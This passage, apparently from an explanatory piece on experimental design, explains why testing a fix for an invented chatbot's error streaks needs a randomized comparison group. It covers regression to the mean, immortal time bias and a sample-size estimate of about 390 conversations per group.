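A trial also needs a comparison group, because many bad stretches end without help. With no mitigation, the invented chatbot has a 30% chance of an error three turns after an error. If researchers intervened after every error and measured a 30% error rate three turns later, they would have found no effect, because the rate would have fallen from 100% to 30% anyway.

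Randomly deciding whether to intervene after the first error in each conversation, then labeling the next several turns in both groups, would be better than comparing conversations in which users happened to correct the chatbot with those in which they didn't. That comparison would bring back immortal time bias, because a conversation has to last long enough for someone to make a correction. With about 390 conversations per group, the randomized test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in b from 60% to 50% at the next turn. Measuring onset would take longer, because the conversations would first have to recover.
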